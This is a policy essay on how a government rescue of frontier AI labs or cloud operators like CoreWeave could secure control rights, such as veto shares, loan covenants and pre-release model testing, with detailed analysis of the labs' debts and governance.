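None of these control rights comes automatically. A government that gives the lab $10 billion without conditions gets none of them, while one that buys loans gets only the rights the original lenders negotiated. Those lenders cared about repayment and had no reason to ask for a say in safety testing.

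The lenders do well in every case. Even when the lab receives the rescue money, they end up with twice as much as the lab keeps in reserve and give up nothing. Their gain makes the government's rights over the lab more expensive but doesn't weaken them. If the lenders agreed to wait for $2 billion of their $4 billion, the operator could cut the lab's bill by that amount, and the government could get the same terms for $8 billion. Congress insisted on similar concessions from Chrysler's banks.

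### What each instrument gives the government

The legal form of the money determines which powers the government has and how long it has them.

| Instrument | What the government can do | When the power usually ends | Main weakness for influencing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Vote on directors and mergers | When it sells the shares | A minority holder can lose every vote |
| Non-voting shares | Collect dividends and gains | When it sells the shares | No say without a separate agreement |
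| Special veto share | Block the decisions on an agreed list | On agreed dates, or never | It cannot block anything missing from the list |
| Loan covenants, the promises a borrower makes to its lender | Demand early repayment after a breach | When the firm repays | Calling in the loan could destroy the firm the government has just saved |
| Guarantee that the government can withdraw | Stop backing the firm's debt after a breach | When the firm repays or refinances the debt | Lenders discount a promise that may disappear |
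| Claim on collateral | Seize and sell pledged assets after a default | When the firm repays | Chips and buildings do not come with decisions about models |

Voting shares give a government only indirect influence over model development, because shareholders elect directors and seldom vote on what a company makes. A government with 10 percent of a lab could ask questions at the annual meeting and still have no right to see a safety test. A board seat would give it access to internal papers, but only one vote among many.

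A loan covenant can set terms for the models themselves, such as requiring a lab to give government testers 60 days with each new model before releasing it. But the standard remedy for a broken covenant is to demand the whole loan back, and a government that has just lent $10 billion to keep a lab alive is unlikely to do that over one skipped test. Smaller penalties are more believable. The government could lend the money in installments and withhold the next one, or raise the interest rate until the lab complies.

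A guarantee that the government can withdraw works somewhat like an insurance policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can sometimes make their customers safer by monitoring them, requiring precautions before providing coverage, and refusing to pay if they break the policy's terms. For this to work, these efforts have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Trout, who is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance could make frontier labs safer, but only if lawmakers impose a carefully designed mandate. He also warns of "charity hazard", in which a firm takes more risks because it expects a bailout.

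If a government cancels a loan guarantee after a breach, it hurts the lender, who may not have known that the lab skipped a test, whereas an insurer that refuses a claim hurts the customer who broke the rules. Lenders would charge for that risk, so the guarantee would lose much of its value to the lab. It would be better for the government to keep covering existing loans after a breach but refuse to guarantee new ones. A lab that borrows every few months would still have a good reason to comply.

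### The US Steel veto share

In June 2025 the US government acquired extensive powers over a large company without paying anything. Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, wanted to buy United States Steel for nearly $15 billion, and the government had prohibited the merger. President Trump made a national security agreement a condition of lifting the prohibition (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Neither company needed a rescue, but the bargaining condition still applies. R was permission to complete the merger, and the companies judged that its value outweighed the burden of the terms.

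The agreement created a "golden share", a single share that gives a government a veto over certain decisions. According to media reports cited in a memo from the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it.

US Steel had to write the vetoes into its certificate of incorporation, which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the text. While Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or his designee to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut or delay promised investments, or make a material acquisition of an American competitor. It also needs consent to price its steel more than 15 percent below a market index over any six-month period.

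Some of the vetoes expire. Until June 2030, the company needs consent to cut base salaries. It also needs consent to close, idle or sell its plants, a requirement that ends in June 2027 for its Granite City Works in Illinois and in June 2035 for most of the others. There are exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control.

The filing names Trump and passes the veto to the Treasury and Commerce departments once he leaves office (Spotlight PA, 2025), although the White House said that the power belongs to whoever is president. Techdirt and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* concluded from this wording that Trump had only a personal veto, not a true golden share. But there is also a share. In a letter to the company on November 20, 2025, Trump (2025) said that he held it, had used it to appoint a Commerce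 Department lawyer to the board, and had chosen an under secretary of commerce to exercise the veto. The letter cites the sixth version of the certificate, but the published list of vetoes comes from the fifth, so anyone relying on a particular veto should check the latest filing.

It is harder to tell whether the share has changed anything. In September 2025 US Steel announced it would stop processing steel at Granite City, then reversed the decision. The White House said the administration had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share (Transport Topics). US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied in an interview that the president had vetoed anything (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). Both accounts could be true, since a threat can work without a formal veto. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described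 the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out" and indicated that it had not needed to use the share (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

Burritt has also said that the share hasn't altered the company's strategy (Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)). If he's right, the terms barely constrain US Steel, because it already intended to do most of what they require. Granite City is better evidence of influence, because the company changed an announced decision under pressure.

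A similar share in a frontier lab could let the government veto the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities or the transfer of the lab's model files abroad. Unlike a loan covenant, this veto could remain in force after the lab repaid the government. But the veto could only block actions, so the government would need a separate agreement to make the lab do something, such as spend more on security.

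The penalty would also need to change. Under US Steel's certificate, any listed action the company takes without consent is void. That works well for a merger, because a court can treat the merger as if it had never happened. But once strangers have downloaded an AI model's files, no court can get every copy back, so the government would need inspectors who could find out about a planned release and stop it.

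A dispute in Canada shows how badly a promise can work without that kind of check. When the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs bought Stelco in 2024, it made a legally binding promise not to reduce the number of unionized workers for five years. In the autumn of 2026 it planned to lay off as many as 500 of them. Its chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, said that nothing in the contract required him to maintain employment "every single day of the five years", according to BTPM's *Stelco layoffs to move forward as US-based owner balks at Ontario's demands* (2026). The government threatened to sue, but analysts and the union expected a lawsuit to take too long to help the workers.

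Canadian law also excuses investors for breaches clearly caused by factors beyond their control. Stelco blamed weak demand and imports. The union replied that Goncalves had publicly supported the American tariffs on Canadian steel, so he could hardly call the trade war an outside event (CityNews' *Union calls Stelco layoff rationale 'disingenuous and contradictory'* (2026)). A lab that had promised "adequate" testing could similarly argue that a competitor's launch had left it no time. The government would do better to specify the tests, the number of days and the official who must approve the release.

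### Owning a company without controlling it

A large stake can give its holder little control, whereas the US Steel share carries a long list of vetoes despite being worth nothing as an investment. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. The company's valuation had been close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake could be worth almost $50 billion. But Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the fund is an entity within Anthropic and that the company had yet to explain how it would govern the fund. Nothing announced so far gives the public a vote on which models Anthropic trains.

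Sam Altman reportedly floated a related idea in July, in which the leading AI companies would each give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). With ordinary voting shares, the fund could still be outvoted by a wide margin every time, and without votes it would have only a financial interest. Even the government's large stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat.

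A contract can secure more from a company than shares can. In 2026 the United Steelworkers union negotiated a tentative agreement with US Steel that includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants with union workers. The union claims that this commitment gives its members more security than the national security agreement alone (WPXI, *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract*, 2026). The union has an interest in praising its own deal, but the agreement does commit US Steel to spend money at specific sites, which a veto over closures cannot do.

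A government can also influence a company without owning a stake in it or having a contract with it. According to Horowitz, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang after he resigned, following pressure from Trump. That kind of pressure can be powerful, but it depends on who is president and what he wants, and it gives safety officials no right to see a model. A government would have more influence over model development if it paid a lab $50 million for two months of access to every new model before release, with the right to delay a dangerous one, than if it bought $50 billion of non-voting shares.

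## Rescuing a frontier AI lab

A frontier lab decides what to train, how to test and secure its models, and when to release them. If a government wants its money to influence those choices, the lab is the most direct recipient.

Even so, an ordinary shareholder or lender has little say in these decisions, and the government would have to negotiate for most of what it wanted.

| Decision | What votes or a loan would normally give | What the government would have to add |
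|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Shareholders can replace directors; a lender can hold back the next installment | Notice of every run above a set size, and approval of the largest |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No right to see the results | Named tests, full results and access for outside testers |
| Protecting model files from theft | Some protection, if the files are collateral | Inspections, with deadlines for repairs |
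| Using a new model inside the lab | Almost nothing | Reports and limits that apply before release |
| Releasing a model | Almost nothing | A veto that outlasts repayment |

The risks of using a model internally are easy to overlook. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a model can become dangerous during training, and that someone could steal or misuse it while the developer is still the only user. A veto over releases would come too late in those cases. She proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. She also wants Congress to authorize a board of experts to approve or reject new training runs. Her proposal is for a government-run project, but a rescue contract could copy the reporting rules almost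 unchanged.

The government can already stop some model releases without paying anyone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Such an order can take a model off the market, but it doesn't let officials read the test results or question plans for the next training run. A rescue adds to the government's influence mainly if it gives officials a say in decisions made before release.

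### What the labs owe

OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and had spent only $46 million in a quarter on buildings and equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Its main obligations are future payments for computing power. By early December it had committed to buy about $750 billion of computing through the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI told investors in February that its computing bill would be around $600 billion, and a July presentation raised that to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Those two figures are spending plans, which a company can cut on its own, whereas it can get out of a commitment only by renegotiating or breaking a contract.

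OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. In the third quarter it lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, $750 billion is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times current annualized revenue. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as data centers open. For 2027, OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion (CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026)), which implies spending of roughly $145 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending didn't change, the company would burn $95 billion that year. The roughly $130 billion it reported having at the end of September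 would last about 16 months at that rate. This estimate is rough because OpenAI has burned more cash since September but would also spend less if it had fewer customers to serve.

OpenAI doesn't need a rescue yet, and the government would have little leverage if it offered one now. The company's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, so selling a 5 percent stake at that price would raise $62.5 billion, and its managers would surely prefer that to a government veto over their models. The government would gain leverage if investors stopped buying, though, and OpenAI has had to reduce both the size of that round and its target valuation. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, claims that OpenAI was still struggling to close the round in December.

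Most of the rescue money would then go to cloud operators, and some of it would pass to their lenders. CoreWeave spent about 23% of its third-quarter revenue on interest, excluding repayments of principal. At that rate, about $230 million of every $1 billion that OpenAI pays CoreWeave goes to interest.

OpenAI could also reject these contracts in chapter 11 bankruptcy, which would leave the suppliers with unsecured claims for damages. Because OpenAI has borrowed so little, its cloud suppliers would probably be its largest creditors, and they would have the most to gain from a rescue. The government should therefore bargain with them before it pays. If they agreed to spread the $750 billion over eight years instead of four, the average yearly bill would fall to $94 billion without any public money. Suppliers with heavy debts of their own couldn't wait that long, though, and some might ask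 the government for help.

Anthropic is in better financial health but has a similar mismatch. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October lists at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can often leave with little or no notice. In June, those customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or roughly 2 cents for every dollar of cloud purchases.

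Anthropic, however, is much further from needing help than OpenAI is. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its initial public offering (IPO), which raised $81 billion.

Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)). A government that paid such a bill in full would mostly be paying for new models, perhaps the ones it was worried about. It could instead fund the existing service and release the training money in installments, after each round of tests. Inspectors would need the lab's computing records to check how the money was used, because Anthropic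 treats its capacity as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

### Who could agree to the terms

A government could not gain control of Anthropic by buying its shares. The ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with the other 50.1 percent, and issuing more stock does not dilute it (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). A government that bought a fifth of the ordinary voting shares would therefore have about 10 percent of the vote. Buying the stock held by Anthropic's strategic business partners wouldn't give it control either. That stock has no votes. It generally converts to voting stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, but those votes still count toward the 49.9 percent.

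The government also wouldn't choose most of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

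In practice the government would have to negotiate with the founders, who have reasons to agree. Their special share pays nothing, but each also holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, so they would lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, along with shareholders' returns, and could accept a costly testing rule without neglecting their duty to investors.

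The same structure could help Anthropic refuse government demands, because directors with a duty to the public could cite that duty. A government with power over a lab may want it to take fewer precautions. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed safeguards on military uses of its Claude models. Anyone who supports a rescue for the sake of safety should therefore want the agreement to list the purposes for which officials may use their powers.

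A veto share like the one at US Steel would also require a change to Anthropic's charter. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the charter in force before the IPO, tentatively reads it as preventing the company from weakening the Trust while the Trust's special share exists. If that protection has survived, the government would need the Trust's consent to take over the Trust's board seats, but perhaps not to gain a narrow veto over releases. Anthropic's board has also set up a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* As a simpler term, the government could ask to receive the committee's papers when its members do.

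OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the publicly known terms of its governance come mainly from its October 2025 restructuring. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

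A government could spend $60 billion on OpenAI shares and still have less say over a model's release than one member of OpenAI's safety committee. It would do better to ask for a seat on the committee, or for the right to see the committee's evidence and refer models to it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured some of the existing safety terms without paying for them, at a time when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring.

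### Whether other labs would fill the gap

Customers' behavior gives some support to David Sacks's claim that other labs would replace one that failed. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January 2026 to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s, according to a Wall Street Journal chart that Freedom Bunker describes. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models, so they probably overrepresent customers who can change labs easily. A bank that has built its systems around one lab's models would take longer to switch.

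Free or cheap models are less convincing substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to let anyone download. The test used a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to penetrate fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. If OpenAI failed, its most demanding customers would probably have to go to another American lab.

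That lab might not have room for them at first, since Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply. The failed lab's data centers would be available, but rivals would need time to move in. They would also have no reason to take on all of its contracts, and Anthropic already has commitments of about the same size. Sacks is therefore mostly right about the users but too optimistic about the suppliers. If a surviving lab can serve the failed lab's customers, the main argument left for a rescue is the risk of contagion.

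The government also gains less influence by rescuing a lab that others can replace. If it made OpenAI wait 60 days before each release, customers could move to a lab that didn't have to wait. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months largely because one new model disappointed people, so its managers would see a long delay as very expensive. A dangerous model could also come from any of the other labs, which would have made no promises to the government.

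If Sacks is wrong and the country can't do without a particular lab, the government can't credibly threaten to let that lab fail, so the lab can hold out for easier terms. The government's bargaining position is strongest when a lab is worth saving but the country could cope without it.

Terms for a single lab could still be useful. Government testers would learn how a frontier lab works from the inside, and lawmakers could later extend tested rules to the whole industry. Some terms could also depend on what other labs do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said that it will host outside evaluators unilaterally but that slowing development requires industry-wide action. A rescue contract could make the commitment to host evaluators enforceable and require the lab to slow down only once its main competitors had accepted the same limit.

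### Labs inside larger companies, and the sale of a failed one

OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs. Alphabet and Meta can fund their labs from older businesses, so the labs are unlikely to go bankrupt on their own. If AI disappointed the parent companies, they would more likely cut the budget, lay off researchers or delay a model. The government couldn't buy shares in just the lab, and the founders of either parent company could outvote it at a shareholder meeting. A program to rescue labs would therefore reach the stand-alone companies but not their richest competitors.

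Those competitors are also the most likely buyers of a failed lab. They could bid for its models in bankruptcy court, and they could hire its researchers without buying anything. The researchers may be worth more than the models, because they can build new ones, while a model released today may look dated within a year.

For a government interested in safety, one of the better arguments for keeping a lab alive is that some kinds of sale would discard its public benefit purpose. A company that bought only Anthropic's models and hired its staff would leave behind the charter and the Trust. A buyer of Anthropic's shares would inherit a company with a public benefit purpose, and KSL reports that the company's directors would remain bound by that purpose even if an outsider obtained the Trust's special share. A sale could also reduce the number of companies racing to release models first, so it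 might not be worse for safety overall, though that would depend largely on the buyer.

Security would be a more immediate concern. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without government help, a lab may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing its model files. A bankrupt lab whose security engineers were leaving would be an easier target. The government could pay those engineers to stay until the court approved a sale, and ask the court to make the buyer keep the lab's testing and security commitments. This very small rescue would save none of the suppliers and almost none of the shareholders' money, but it would protect the model files, which are the asset that could do the most harm in the wrong hands.

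### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

Several politicians and executives have proposed that the public own part of the leading labs even if none is in trouble. Quartz reports that Sam Altman first pitched his public fund to the Trump administration in 2025, and that it would distribute its returns to American citizens. In June 2026 OpenAI was in talks with the administration about a government stake, but neither side had disclosed the terms, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

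On November 1, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, still described President Trump as interested in federal stakes. She objected that stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. The newsletter essay *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* describes another version, in which labs trade shares for federal land, faster energy permits, access to the power grid and security clearances. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further by moving half the equity of the top AI companies into a public fund and giving the government board seats and votes.

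| Proposal | What the public would own | Say over models |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's public wealth fund | 5 percent of each leading lab, in the version reported in July | None from the shares alone |
| Talks between OpenAI and the administration | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Shares in exchange for land, permits and power | A passive stake | None, unless the permits carry conditions |
| Sanders's fund | 50 percent, with board seats and votes | Potentially large, if the law also changes how the labs elect directors |

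The labs' own charters would limit how much control Sanders's plan gave the government. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry about 25 percent of the general vote, and the Trust would still elect most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the directors. Congress could override these arrangements, but if it were willing to do that, it could also write the testing rules into law without acquiring shares.

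Exchanging shares for permits might give the government more influence than supporters of the exchange intend. A lab that needs a new power connection every year has to keep returning to the government for approval, and officials could make each approval depend on security or testing, an opportunity that a donated stake doesn't give them.

### A regulator that owns shares

Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong reason to go easy on safety regulation and to rescue the company if it got into trouble. In November 2025 she asked the White House for assurances that it would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors. The essay on stakes in frontier labs makes the same point, noting that officials would have to decide whether to require an expensive test or open an antitrust case while the Treasury held the company's stock.

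A 5 percent public stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's latest valuation. If a six-month delay to a new model cut the share price by 10 percent, the public would lose more than $6 billion on paper. Newspapers would report that loss the same day, but they would never report the accident that the delay prevented.

The best reply is that the government already profits when the labs do. It takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so adding a 5 percent stake would not change its incentives much. It also pays for much of the damage when something goes badly wrong, which private investors do not, so on this view it has more reason to be careful as a shareholder than the investors it replaces.

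It would be a mistake to rely on that reply for every kind of stake.

 

Tax gives the government an interest in every company's profits, while shares in one lab give it a reason to favor that lab over its competitors. The comparison with tax is therefore a fairly strong defense of a small stake in every leading lab, held by an independent fund with no role in regulation. It is a weak defense of a large stake in a single rescued lab, especially if the Commerce Department manages the stake. That department already exercises the government's veto at US Steel and contains its main testing body for AI models.

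A rescue can avoid much of the conflict by separating control from profit, as Anthropic has done with the special shares held by its founders and its Trust. The government could lend the money and take a veto share that pays nothing. It would still want the lab to earn enough to repay the loan, but it would gain nothing from a higher share price, and its financial interest would end once the loan was repaid.

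### Firms that expect a rescue

The prospect of a rescue can change a lab's behavior long before it needs one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is considering a computing contract with a 60 percent chance of earning $30 billion and a 40 percent chance of losing $50 billion. The lab would lose $2 billion on average, so it should turn the contract down. If it expects the government to absorb $20 billion of any loss, it would gain $6 billion on average, so it should sign. That $8 billion improvement comes entirely from taxpayers, who would lose the same amount on average.

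This is the charity hazard that Trout warns about. He lists it alongside "judgment-proofness", which means that a company lacks the assets to pay for all the harm it might cause. No lab could pay for a true catastrophe, so the hope of a bailout may not make labs much more careless about the worst accidents. It could matter more for accidents that a lab could barely afford, and for financial risks such as the contract above. Suppliers may also become less careful if they think the government will pay a lab's bills.

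Refusing all help has dangers too. Trout counts financial distress as another distortion, because a company fighting to survive may make choices it would otherwise avoid. A lab with two months of cash left might cut its security team or release a model before testing is finished. If labs believed a promise never to rescue them, it would encourage them to be careful while they had plenty of money, but it would not restrain a lab that was already running out.

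Insurers deal with a similar problem by making customers bear part of each loss. In a rescue, shareholders should lose most of their investment and suppliers should accept lower or later payments before the public pays. The government could also publish its conditions in advance. A lab that expected a rescue would then also expect inspectors and a veto over its releases, and might keep more cash as a result.

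### Whether government testers could enforce the terms

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, is the obvious body to check a lab's compliance. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. It finds that CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and that a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

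A rescue contract could give CAISI the power that OpenAI's proposal leaves out. It could also take effect sooner than a regulation. Khan notes that agencies usually have to consult the public before they change binding rules, but federal law exempts loans, grants and contracts from that requirement. The lab would want a deadline, because an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up the lab's business indefinitely. One compromise would give CAISI 60 days and let it extend the period once if it explained its concerns in writing.

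According to Khan, researchers have no agreed test for whether a model might escape human control, or for how far it can speed up the development of its successors. A contract that required a model to pass such a test would invite disputes over what counted as passing. A safer contract would guarantee testers access to the model and the lab's records, and let them delay a release for stated reasons. Khan also warns that OpenAI's proposal would let a lab decide what to leave out of its public safety reports. She suggests that the lab file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator, which a rescue contract could easily require.

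CAISI would have to work quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 by the end of November. If each had needed a 60-day review, CAISI would have been testing two or three OpenAI models at once, so the contract should probably reserve full reviews for models substantially more capable than the last one tested. CAISI has shown that it can answer a narrow question quickly. It and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after the model's release. A full review would cover many more risks and need many more people, but the cost would be small compared with the rescue. One-tenth of 1 percent of a $60 billion rescue would give the testers $60 million.

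## Rescuing a specialist AI cloud operator such as CoreWeave

CoreWeave is one of the large AI companies most likely to need a rescue. It doesn't train frontier models and has no say in when labs release them, but it knows a lot about how labs use its machines.

### Where the debt sits

CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026, or $66.2 billion including leases, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026). The table breaks down the $47.5 billion by expected source of repayment. The loan figures come from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a financial newsletter that compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements clause by clause. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

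| Type of debt | Owed at Sept 30, 2026 | First source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Three older chip loans | $6.4 billion | Payments from particular customers |
| Four newer chip loans | $11.2 billion | Payments from particular customers |
| Financing from equipment and software vendors | $6.9 billion | The parent company |
| Revolving credit line | $1.2 billion | The parent company |
| Notes and other debt | About $21.8 billion | The parent company |

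The parent also guarantees most of the chip loans. The exceptions are the DDTL 4.0 loan and the part of the DDTL 3.0 loan owed by one of its two borrowers. According to press accounts, which use a slightly lower total, $41.6 billion of the debt is recourse and $5.2 billion is non-recourse. Most of CoreWeave's lenders would therefore have a claim against the parent if it failed.

The two press figures for repayments due in 2027, $6.2 billion and nearly $11 billion, probably come from different dates. Cape Fear Advisors found that the amount rose from $6,184 million at the end of June to $10,974 million at the end of September.

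### How the chip loans work

CoreWeave signs a customer, then borrows to buy the chips that customer needs. It sets up a special-purpose vehicle to own the chips and take out a delayed-draw term loan, or DDTL. As equipment arrives, the vehicle draws another installment of the loan and buys the chips from CoreWeave. The customer's payments go into the vehicle's own bank account, where the lenders have first claim on the cash and CoreWeave gets what is left.

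The loan seldom covers the whole cost. Under an agreement from August 2026, lenders advance at most 70 percent of the spending on equipment, so the parent must supply at least $300 million of a $1 billion purchase. Other agreements cover between 60 and 90 percent, depending mainly on how creditworthy the customer is. On its November earnings call, CoreWeave said its next loan would cover more than 90 percent.

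DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, is the clearest example of the lenders' protections. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows that the lenders have a claim on nearly all of the borrowing subsidiary's assets and on the parent's shares in it. After a default, they could take over the subsidiary, which owns the machines, without having to remove the hardware. The subsidiary must also hold enough cash to cover about three months of loan payments and operating costs.

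Some loans are backed by contracts with several customers, and those contracts can be shorter than the loan. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion delayed-draw term loan, DDTL 5.5, runs for about five years, while the contracts backing it average three. CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the machines to other customers, so the lenders are counting on customers still wanting the chips.

Because of these loans, CoreWeave can borrow more easily than its overall finances suggest. In early December it completed the Meta-backed loan its banks had been preparing. It borrowed $4.35 billion at three percentage points above the benchmark rate, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply against a contract with a customer like Meta, but not on its own credit, so a government would have more leverage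 over the costs that fall on the parent company.

### A loan to cover the 2027 repayments

If CoreWeave's customers kept paying, the government could lend it much less than the $11 billion due in 2027, because those payments should cover the installments on the chip loans. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that, at the third quarter's pace of repayment, 43 to 62 percent of the 2027 principal lies outside those loans. That leaves the parent company to find between $4.7 billion and $6.8 billion.

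CoreWeave could cover much of this itself if it stopped expanding. It expects its annualized revenue to reach $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026. In the third quarter its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, was 62 percent of revenue. At that margin, annual revenue of $20.5 billion would produce about $12.7 billion. CoreWeave would need about $15.4 billion to pay the $11 billion of principal and $4.4 billion of interest, based on the $1.1 billion a quarter it expects for the end of 2026. The shortfall would be roughly $2.7 billion, about a quarter of the hypothetical rescue.

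The true gap would be larger. When CoreWeave delivers service that customers paid for in advance, it records revenue but receives no new cash. As of March, it had also signed leases worth at least $40.7 billion that had not yet begun, and it would owe rent on those buildings even if it left them empty. Still, a government should ask for a forecast without new construction before it lends $11 billion, because a loan that size could pay for expansion.

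Vendors would probably receive much of the money the parent needed, because the financing they provided falls due between 2026 and 2030, while the parent notes listed in the first-quarter filing mature in 2030 and 2031. Noteholders would also benefit, since the parent could keep paying them interest. The government could lend less by asking vendors to wait longer for repayment.

CoreWeave wouldn't have accepted strict terms for such a loan in early December, when it still had unused credit and customer prepayments coming. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, projected that the parent company would raise less than $5 billion in new debt through 2027, Gulf News reported. CoreWeave would be much more willing to accept strict terms if customers stopped paying in advance, because prepayments fund construction and daily operations.

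None of this would change how a lab behaves. OpenAI and Meta would keep renting the same machines under the same contracts, and neither would have a reason to run extra safety tests because its cloud provider had refinanced.

### New shares to finish the data centers

CoreWeave's operations generated $5.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, but it spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment, Globes reported. A government could buy new shares to help pay for unfinished data centers.

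If private lenders covered 70 percent of equipment costs and $10 billion of government money paid the rest, CoreWeave could buy about $33 billion of equipment, $23 billion of it with private loans. Nvidia and other suppliers would receive most of the money early. Existing lenders would also gain, because shareholders absorb losses before creditors do.

Customers who had paid in advance would have an easily overlooked interest in this rescue. *CoreWeave* (2026), a later article in the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter on the company's customer contracts, describes OpenAI's right to cancel an order after events outside CoreWeave's control (force majeure) delay it by 30 days. OpenAI could then recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave hadn't yet earned, but CoreWeave may already have spent that money on construction. If public money finished the building on time, OpenAI wouldn't have to seek a refund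 from a struggling company.

At CoreWeave's closing share price of $48.73 on November 10, 2026, $10 billion would buy the government about 205 million new shares. That is about 27 percent of the company, based on the number of shares outstanding in April. If the government bought ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each, it would have only about 13 percent of the votes, because another class of existing shares carries ten votes each. Even a majority of the votes would give it control of the data centers but not of the models that customers train there.

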